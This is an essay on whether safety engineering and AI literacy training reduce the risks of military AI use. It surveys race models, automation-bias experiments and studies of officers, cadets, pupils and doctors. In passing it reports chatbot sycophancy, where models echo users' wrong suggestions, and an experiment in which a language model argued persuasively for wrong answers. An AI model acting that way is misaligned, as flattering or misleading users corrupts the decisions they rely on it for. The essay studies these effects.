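Measurements in everyday life usually find smaller effects. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of new car safety standards by driving more dangerously, but *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says later work proved his results wrong. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that closer contact offset at most part of the mask's protection. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites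 one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them. Trammell also expects the offset to be partial in most cases, but notes especially strong evidence for a large one in NASCAR racing, where a little extra speed often wins. The situation of an army facing a rival is probably closer to racing than to everyday driving.

### Racing a rival

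*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI either succeeds, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

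Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives:

*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If µ (the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting) and *e* (the enmity between teams) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. For two teams, halving *e* or doubling µ reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

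Halving the speed lost to precautions has the same effect as doubling µ. This favours verification training that officers complete in peacetime over a rule that makes them wait for a second source in battle, even if both would catch the same errors.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares states that know only their own capability with states that know everyone's. The paper finds that, unless a small lead almost decides the race, openness is safer because states that discover a wide gap in capability compete less.

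In these models everyone chooses once, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states wait and learn. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without risk of disaster. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

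They show that making the most powerful version safer can raise the total risk. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is low and one state is ahead. Both states wait if using the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but both states will use the most powerful version once they are level. Below 17 per cent, both use it immediately. Engineers who cut the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Cutting the risk below 16 per cent would then make a disaster less likely, because both states would already be using the most powerful version.

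The sudden jumps probably arise partly because each state has so few options. Modeling Cooperation's *announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which describes a related model by Trager and others, accepts that competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but calls a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety work is more likely to help between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway. This is somewhat encouraging for safety research on weapons that the United States and China will field regardless, though greater enmity never lowers the total risk in their model and often raises it.

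They also find that a hostile state that is slightly behind may take more risks than one that has caught up, because it can win only by using technology it barely understands. A state that has caught up can get the same performance more safely, and one that is too far behind to win gives up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between a safe move and an unsafe one that paid more and moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players with a 60 per cent maximum chose the unsafe move about as often as those with a 90 per cent maximum, which counts against strong risk compensation, at least when the danger remains high. Players were more likely to choose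 the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, so they need confirming in a new experiment.

A race also leaves less time to learn what can go wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies whose safety knowledge grows month by month. Its inputs are assumptions from a scenario, not measured data. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Raising each company's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power reduces that chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research, which extends the race to 69 months, reduces it to 4.1 per cent. Audits without a speed limit do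 not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. If weapons programmes work similarly, a defence ministry that pays for more testing but keeps its delivery date will get only a small part of the possible reduction in risk.

### Why people check a reliable system less

Better engineering can also change how users behave. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures and take over when they occur. People do this badly because their attention drifts when nothing happens and their skills fade without practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

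An analyst who checks 50 identifications a day from a program that errs once in 10,000 will meet an error about once every 200 working days. In all her other checks she finds that the program was right, so skipping checks looks like a sensible way to save time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with no automated aid did better at a monitoring task than people whose aid was very reliable but not perfect.

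The difficulty of checking a recommendation also matters. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found automation bias even among people with only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis and checking was complicated. A course that tells analysts to verify a target will achieve little if verifying it means searching five databases. Engineers could make checking easier by showing the original image next to the recommendation.

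Complacency can offset safety work only up to a limit, because users can't accept more than 100 per cent of errors. If they accept half of them now, acceptance can at most double, so a tenfold cut in the error rate would leave at most a fifth as many accepted errors per use. The number of uses has no such limit, so growth in use is the bigger long-run threat to safety engineering.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

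In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. Precautions can add to the problem because they are extra parts. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

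Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong, such as air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers. These organisations did complex, fast-moving work with very few disasters. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a culture that let junior people stop an operation. A sailor on a carrier's deck who sees a hazard can halt a landing without asking an officer. Schneider's three measures rest on the assumption that armies can run their AI systems in much the same way.

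This dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents, because Perrow's supporters can explain a long safe record by saying that the accident has not happened yet, and their opponents can blame any accident on bad management. Aircraft carrier crews practise the same landings thousands of times and learn from the failures, but nobody can practise the first clash between two countries' automated forces. Those forces would also form a single, tightly coupled system that no organisation manages, even if both armies were excellent. Perrow's view seems more convincing for such a clash, and the Berkeley group's for an analyst who checks targets every day.

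### Confidence in nuclear forces

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks people's views on AI in nuclear forces should depend on why they believe there has been no accidental nuclear war. Those who credit luck should see adding software as inherently risky, while those who credit skill and planning should think training can keep the risk manageable.

Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and allow them to retaliate. Such governments can keep slower, human-run procedures. A government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike has more reason to automate its warning or response, and he suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find this more tempting. Making their missiles harder to destroy might therefore do more to keep AI out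 of launch decisions than a course on AI's limits.

Misplaced confidence in AI raises the risk. An officer who trusts an early-warning algorithm too much is less likely to recognise a false alarm, and a leader who overrates AI surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. Too little trust can also be dangerous, if an accurate system detects that an alarm is false and nobody believes it. Horowitz expects the greatest danger when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. In an example from Stafford and his co-authors, the danger also peaks at intermediate levels of safety, when a technology is safe enough that states are tempted to use it but still too dangerous to use.

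Well-founded confidence does not always make a crisis more stable. It does when a country is confident that its own forces would survive an attack. But if AI could track a rival's missile submarines, the rival would have good reason to fear a first strike and might launch early in a crisis. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make submarines easy to find.

### What researchers would have to measure

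Growth in use is the easiest of the missing quantities to measure. Armed forces could compare how often staff used a system before and after a safety upgrade or training course, and check whether they moved it to harder tasks. If harmful errors per use halve and use less than doubles, the army is safer. Armed forces could also ask commanders how much more they would use the system if errors were no concern. A large increase would mean that fear of errors is holding them back, and Trammell's model predicts the most compensation in that case.

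Trainers could measure complacency by inserting known errors into a system's output at different rates and recording how the share of errors that users accept changes as errors become rarer. Measuring the error rate of a very reliable system takes more work. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 error-free trials under conditions that resemble war.

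Perrow and the Berkeley group differ on whether safeguards fail together. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if they fail independently, but may miss almost one in ten if both rely on the same faulty data. Investigators can estimate how often safeguards fail together by recording which ones failed and which worked in each accident or near miss.

Using the race models also requires knowing how much each precaution reduces speed, what the rival believes, and how the rival will respond. Testers can measure only the loss of speed. An army could know its own error rates precisely and still not know whether announcing a safer weapon would reassure its rival or lead the rival to deploy its own weapon sooner.

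## Experiments on whether knowing about AI improves judgement

Schneider expects people who understand AI's limits to be less overconfident in it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tested a similar idea in an experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In China and Russia they reached only city residents.

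As in the later US Military Academy study, participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy and could change most answers after receiving advice. They identified the aircraft by wing taper, wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Half of the ten that followed were harder to identify. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

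The advice came at random from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either could be extensively tested or still in testing. Half of the advice was wrong, so following every recommendation would have been about as accurate as tossing a coin.

### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn also rated each participant's AI background on an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity, meaning how much someone has heard, read or studied about AI, makes up two fifths of the index. Experience of programming and of using AI applications makes up another two fifths, and the score on two quiz questions makes up the rest. They predicted that people with no background would distrust the algorithm, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would trust it about the right amount.

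The results had roughly this shape. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after receiving AI advice.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but it differs from the one Schneider describes. She thinks the people who know least are the most likely to overrate a technology, whereas in this experiment they were less easily swayed than people with a middling background. The survey also did not measure how good participants thought their knowledge of AI was, so it cannot show that the middle group relied on the algorithm because they overestimated their expertise.

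Education is supposed to move people towards the right-hand column, and the evidence there is thin. Only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model for the combined index is:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k* + 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

Here *p* is the chance of changing an answer, *B* is AI background, and *k* covers everything else, such as age and country. If *p* is 20 per cent when *B* is 0, it peaks at 25 per cent when *B* is 0.42 and falls to 16 per cent when *B* is 1. But nobody scored 1, and at 0.86, the highest score in the summary of the sample, the formula gives about 19 per cent. The best-informed participants therefore relied on the algorithm about as much as the least informed.

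Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and in that range the formula's curve shows reliance on AI rising with background. The simple averages peak earlier, at about 0.2, close to the typical participant's score. A short course for beginners might therefore increase their reliance or reduce it, depending on which analysis is more accurate. Neither analysis uses data that followed the same people as they learned.

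Half the advice was right, so a participant who changed an answer may also have used the algorithm well to correct a mistake. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who did badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. This is better evidence for education than the curve is, although people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways.

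Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. Participants who identified none of the practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate at which participants changed their answers by less than 2 percentage points.

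### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and reported the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

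The cadets knew much more about AI. Fourteen per cent answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the full public sample. The cadets were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the young members of the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors on the easier aircraft for which an AI gave advice, because participants could see enough of these aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets made commission errors in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

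In about half of those trials the advice was correct, so nobody could have made the error. A regression therefore used only the 870 trials with wrong advice across both groups, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The estimated error rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). A military planner needs to know what share of a system's errors its users will accept, and these figures are closer to that. On either measure, the cadets' error rate was less than half the public's.

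The real gap between cadets and the public may be even wider, because wrong advice can spoil only answers that were initially right, and cadets had more of those. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the later rounds were about as good, wrong advice made cadets abandon roughly one in ten of their right answers, and the public one in three.

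Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But these percentages are also shares of all trials, and only about half of those trials had correct advice. Read literally, they mean that participants rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations.

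More probably, the count includes people who rejected no advice, because their first answer was already right and they kept it when the algorithm gave the same answer. If cadets were right at the first attempt more often, as they were in practice, a similar total would mean that fewer of them had rejected good advice. The published figures do not show whether the two groups differed in aversion.

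Cadets paid more attention than the public to how much testing the adviser had been through. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates barely differed, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description is honest, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A supplier that exaggerated its testing would mislead cadets more than the public.

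### Was it their education?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as an effect of training, but Kahn and colleagues think only that the cadets' education probably made the difference and say they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

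The study did not randomly assign participants to attend West Point, so the students differed from the public in more than their education. The academy selects its students, and those who took part had volunteered by answering an email. All of them were at an American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. They also expect to use such systems in combat one day, which gives them a reason to take the task seriously.

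The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person would still be a beginner with AI in 2025. But Horowitz and Kahn found that beginners with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow an algorithm. If the public had moved from no knowledge to a little, the gap might have been even bigger in a 2025 survey. However, three years of stories about chatbots inventing facts might have made people warier and narrowed it.

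Differences in the cadets' skill at the task are another possible explanation. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has more reason to ignore an algorithm that labels it hostile than someone who is guessing. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a practice score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time will still get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in skill.

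The same regression makes it hard to attribute the difference in error rates between cadets and civilians to knowledge of AI. Participants with more AI background made very slightly more errors, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression also adjusts for AI background, so the gap between 8.3 and 18.2 per cent is an estimate for cadets and civilians with the same amount of it. If the cadets' education helped, it did so through something the AI background index doesn't measure, such as practice at deciding under pressure or a habit of checking.

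AI knowledge could still have mattered, because the regression assumes a straight-line relationship between background and errors and could miss one that rises and then falls. Adding the squared term from the nine-country study would test this. On that study's formula, the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where reliance on AI is highest, which does not fit Kahn and colleagues' view that cadets are further along the curve towards good calibration. The comparison is loose, because Kahn and colleagues gave the quiz more weight in the cadets' index.

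The experiment could not test omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. An air-defence officer also has to notice attacks that the software has missed, which is a different skill from resisting a wrong label.

West Point could test at little expense whether its teaching works. It could choose half of a year group by lottery to take the AI course a term early, then give everyone the aircraft task before the other half takes the course.

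### Knowing about AI and knowing how well one has done

Part of being overconfident in a machine is overestimating what one has achieved with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, the participants solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and people who had attempted the same problems unaided in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

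Those who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Both measures also depend on people's opinions of themselves, and someone who overrates their understanding of AI may also overrate their test score, whatever they really know. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how well they did on a science task with a chatbot. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it does suggest that an army should not choose its AI users by asking them how well they understand the technology.

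In a further study, Fernandes and colleagues offered people money for estimating their scores accurately. ChatGPT raised scores by more than three points, but participants who used it still overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, about as much as those without it (3.9).

The researchers also looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, which resembles this effect. Based on their model, the researchers attribute the pattern to a general tendency to overestimate, and they found that ChatGPT users of low ability were no worse at judging themselves than users of high ability. People who worked unaided did show the effect. If this is right, a programme that warned only novices would miss many of the people who need it, because strong reasoners using AI also overestimate their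 performance.

Motivation helps a little when the AI is bad. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually answered the questions wrongly. People got 27 per cent of answers right without AI and 9 per cent with it. Paying for accuracy raised the score with AI to 16 per cent. Motivation might help cadets more if they expect their lives to depend on such systems, which could explain some of their advantage over the public.

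### Teaching people how AI works

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 19 Estonian school pupils a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. Another 17 read only a short general introduction. All the pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

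Pupils who had read the full text, which described ChatGPT's limits, accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers and the others accepted 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37 per cent of the right answers, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they misjudged ChatGPT's advice on 43 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 37.5 per cent for the others, yet they said the text had taught them more about how to use ChatGPT.

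Puppart and Aru tested only 36 pupils, and their results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise, so the study does not show that a text about a chatbot's general weaknesses is useless. The pupils also spent only about four minutes reading. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin, users read that the AI performs worse on data unlike those it has seen before. Users can learn from that warning when to be suspicious, which they cannot learn from a list of general weaknesses.

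Users can also cause the errors they are supposed to catch. Chatbots tend to agree with the person asking, so an officer who suggests that a ship is carrying weapons may get an answer that supports her. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a lesson in AI literacy and prompt writing. The lesson made the chatbot less likely to repeat users' wrong rankings, which improved its advice. But users' mistakes still got into the answers, and when they did, both the advice and the users' final results got worse. Koyuturk et al. conclude that teaching alone may not be enough and that the systems need to change as well.

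### What officers say about trust

Senior officers seem more sceptical of AI than the worry about automation bias implies. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. In October 2023 each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions differed in features such as the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the resulting casualties, and the rules governing its use.

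Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.62 for a substantially precise one and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control over it or international rules applied. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

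The study shows that officers want the right things from a system, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat the system's output. The descriptions told them how many civilians had died and how much the technology had contributed to the mission, which no officer knows when a recommendation appears on the screen. People are also poor at predicting their own use of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33 per cent of a set of tasks, but people given those tasks used it for 47 per cent. For the easy tasks, predicted use was 20 per cent and actual use was 38 per cent.

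Distrust does not necessarily stop officers from endorsing a system either. Lushenko (2023) warned of this in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* and called it a serious problem. An officer might endorse a system she distrusts because her superiors have already bought it or because she thinks the enemy has one. More education about AI's limits would add to her doubts without removing either reason.

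### What teaching facts about AI can be expected to do

An officer who knows a general fact about AI, such as that language models sometimes invent things, cannot tell from it whether the recommendation in front of her is invented. Such facts can only make her more sceptical of every recommendation, and the Estonian pupils who read them rejected more good advice. If the system is usually right, this scepticism could easily do more harm than good.

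Facts about a particular system are more useful, because they help a user judge when to doubt it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for educating users, but points out that a benchmark score of 85 per cent means little to most of them, and suggests giving them plain reports of how a model is likely to behave. For a targeting program, such a report might give its error rate at night, in snow and against decoys. The cadets' response to the testing label suggests that trained users would act on such information. This kind of education depends on safety engineering, because someone must first test the system.

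General AI knowledge probably has only a small effect at the moment of decision. Even if AI background caused the whole pattern in the nine-country study, raising someone's score from the level at which people changed their answers most often to the highest in the sample would reduce their chance of changing an answer from 25 to 19 per cent, and some of the changes prevented would have been good ones. The difference between cadets and the public is bigger, but measured AI background does not explain it. Practice at the task and at checking advice looks at least as promising as general AI knowledge.

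General knowledge may be more useful to officials deciding which systems to buy and what to use them for, since they have months to ask questions and don't have to respond to an algorithm's disagreement under time pressure. None of these experiments tested that kind of decision. A short briefing could even be counterproductive for a leader who has to act on AI advice in a crisis. It would probably move a new president from the bottom of Horowitz and Kahn's scale to near the middle, where participants were most willing to change their minds because an algorithm disagreed with them.

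## Experiments on training people to question AI output

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were testing ways to make people check a computer's advice. Much of the early work used flight simulators, because airline pilots were among the first skilled workers to take instructions from a computer.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, first measured how often people fail to check a computer aid. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a target on a screen while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was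 sometimes wrong.

These students guessed on average that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Although they underestimated the aid, they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. General doubt about a machine evidently does not make people check a particular instruction. Even so, the aid raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, so removing it would have led to more errors.

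### Orders, lessons and a second pair of eyes

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, working as 48 pairs and 48 solo crews. She told some crews that they could check the aid against the gauges and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also gave them a short lesson on automation bias, which explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared next to every instruction.

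| Instruction | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", plus the lesson on bias | 2.59 |

The lesson cut commission errors by a third compared with the ordinary instruction, but it made no difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), reported the same split. This makes sense, because a user can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to check when the system misses an event.

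Skitka concluded that the order to check had no effect. But with about 32 crews in each group, the difference between 3.84 and 3.31 could be chance or a modest real benefit. The gap between the order alone and the order plus the lesson is also only about one and a half times its standard error. The experiment gives good evidence that the whole package works better than ordinary instruction, but much weaker evidence about which part of it works.

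Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member helped. The second student shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to do multiplication problems, much as a real co-pilot has other duties. Professional pilots flying in pairs in a parallel NASA simulation also showed automation bias. So an army that has a second officer approve each target should not assume that this officer will catch what the first one missed.

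Making people answer for their decisions has had better results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. The effect of accountability probably depends on what people must answer for. If an air-defence unit punishes officers for ignoring a true warning but forgives them for acting on a false one, accountability will push them towards obeying the machine.

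### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Warning people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analysed results for 23 of them. A computer aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it did fail during training, missing two of ten faults.

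In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard a warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the groups had similar failure rates (22 and 18 per cent). The warned group had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. In an air-defence unit the first miss might be a real attack, so it is much better to learn this in a classroom.

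The students learned a narrow lesson, however. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of them ordered the wrong repair, and the rate was almost the same across the groups. A fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent. Trainees seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. A course for a targeting system would therefore need to include missed vehicles, wrong labels and probably out-of-date coordinates.

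Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this literature and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They are right that nobody has eliminated it. But an army would still benefit from cutting commission errors by a third, or missed faults from 80 to 18 per cent.

### Doctors who had taken the course

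Doctors using chatbots are the closest recent parallel to officers using AI advisers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

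Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

Those averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on these, doctors given flawed advice in the other three cases named the right diagnosis there about 62 per cent of the time, nearly 30 percentage points below the control group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may be even greater.

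The trial shows that doctors are still vulnerable after a fairly long course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor in both groups had taken it and there is no measure of how many points untrained doctors would have lost.

Professional experience gives some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists time to come to trust it. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers were therefore wrong more than half the time in these cases, and many of the people who will use military AI are closer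 to the inexperienced group.

### Practice with a chatbot, and finding out who was right

Training can also help people handle a chatbot's answers better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 76 French pupils attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging whether a prompt suited the task and whether the answer was good enough. Two days later, they and 40 other pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

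Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, while the others accepted 66.7 per cent. The workshop pupils accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the others did (74.4 against 79.2 per cent). After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. This is more encouraging than the result from Estonia, where reading about ChatGPT's faults mainly led pupils to reject good answers. But the researchers allocated whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question is also a weak check, because the chatbot may repeat its mistake more fluently.

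Training people to get more out of AI may do harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested management consultants on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84 per cent of those working without AI answered correctly, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who were also briefly trained to use it.

Feedback may explain much of why some training works and some does not. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five hard reasoning questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer in one condition and the wrong answer in another. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

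When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a model that had been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, participants could not tell which model to trust, even after several conversations. The model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that had been right 38 per cent.

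Intelligence analysts often get no feedback on whether their judgments were right. An analyst may never learn whether a convoy was carrying missiles, so she may not learn when an AI system is wrong, even after years of working with it. Trainers can supply this feedback by using old cases whose outcomes are known, or by planting errors and revealing them the same day.

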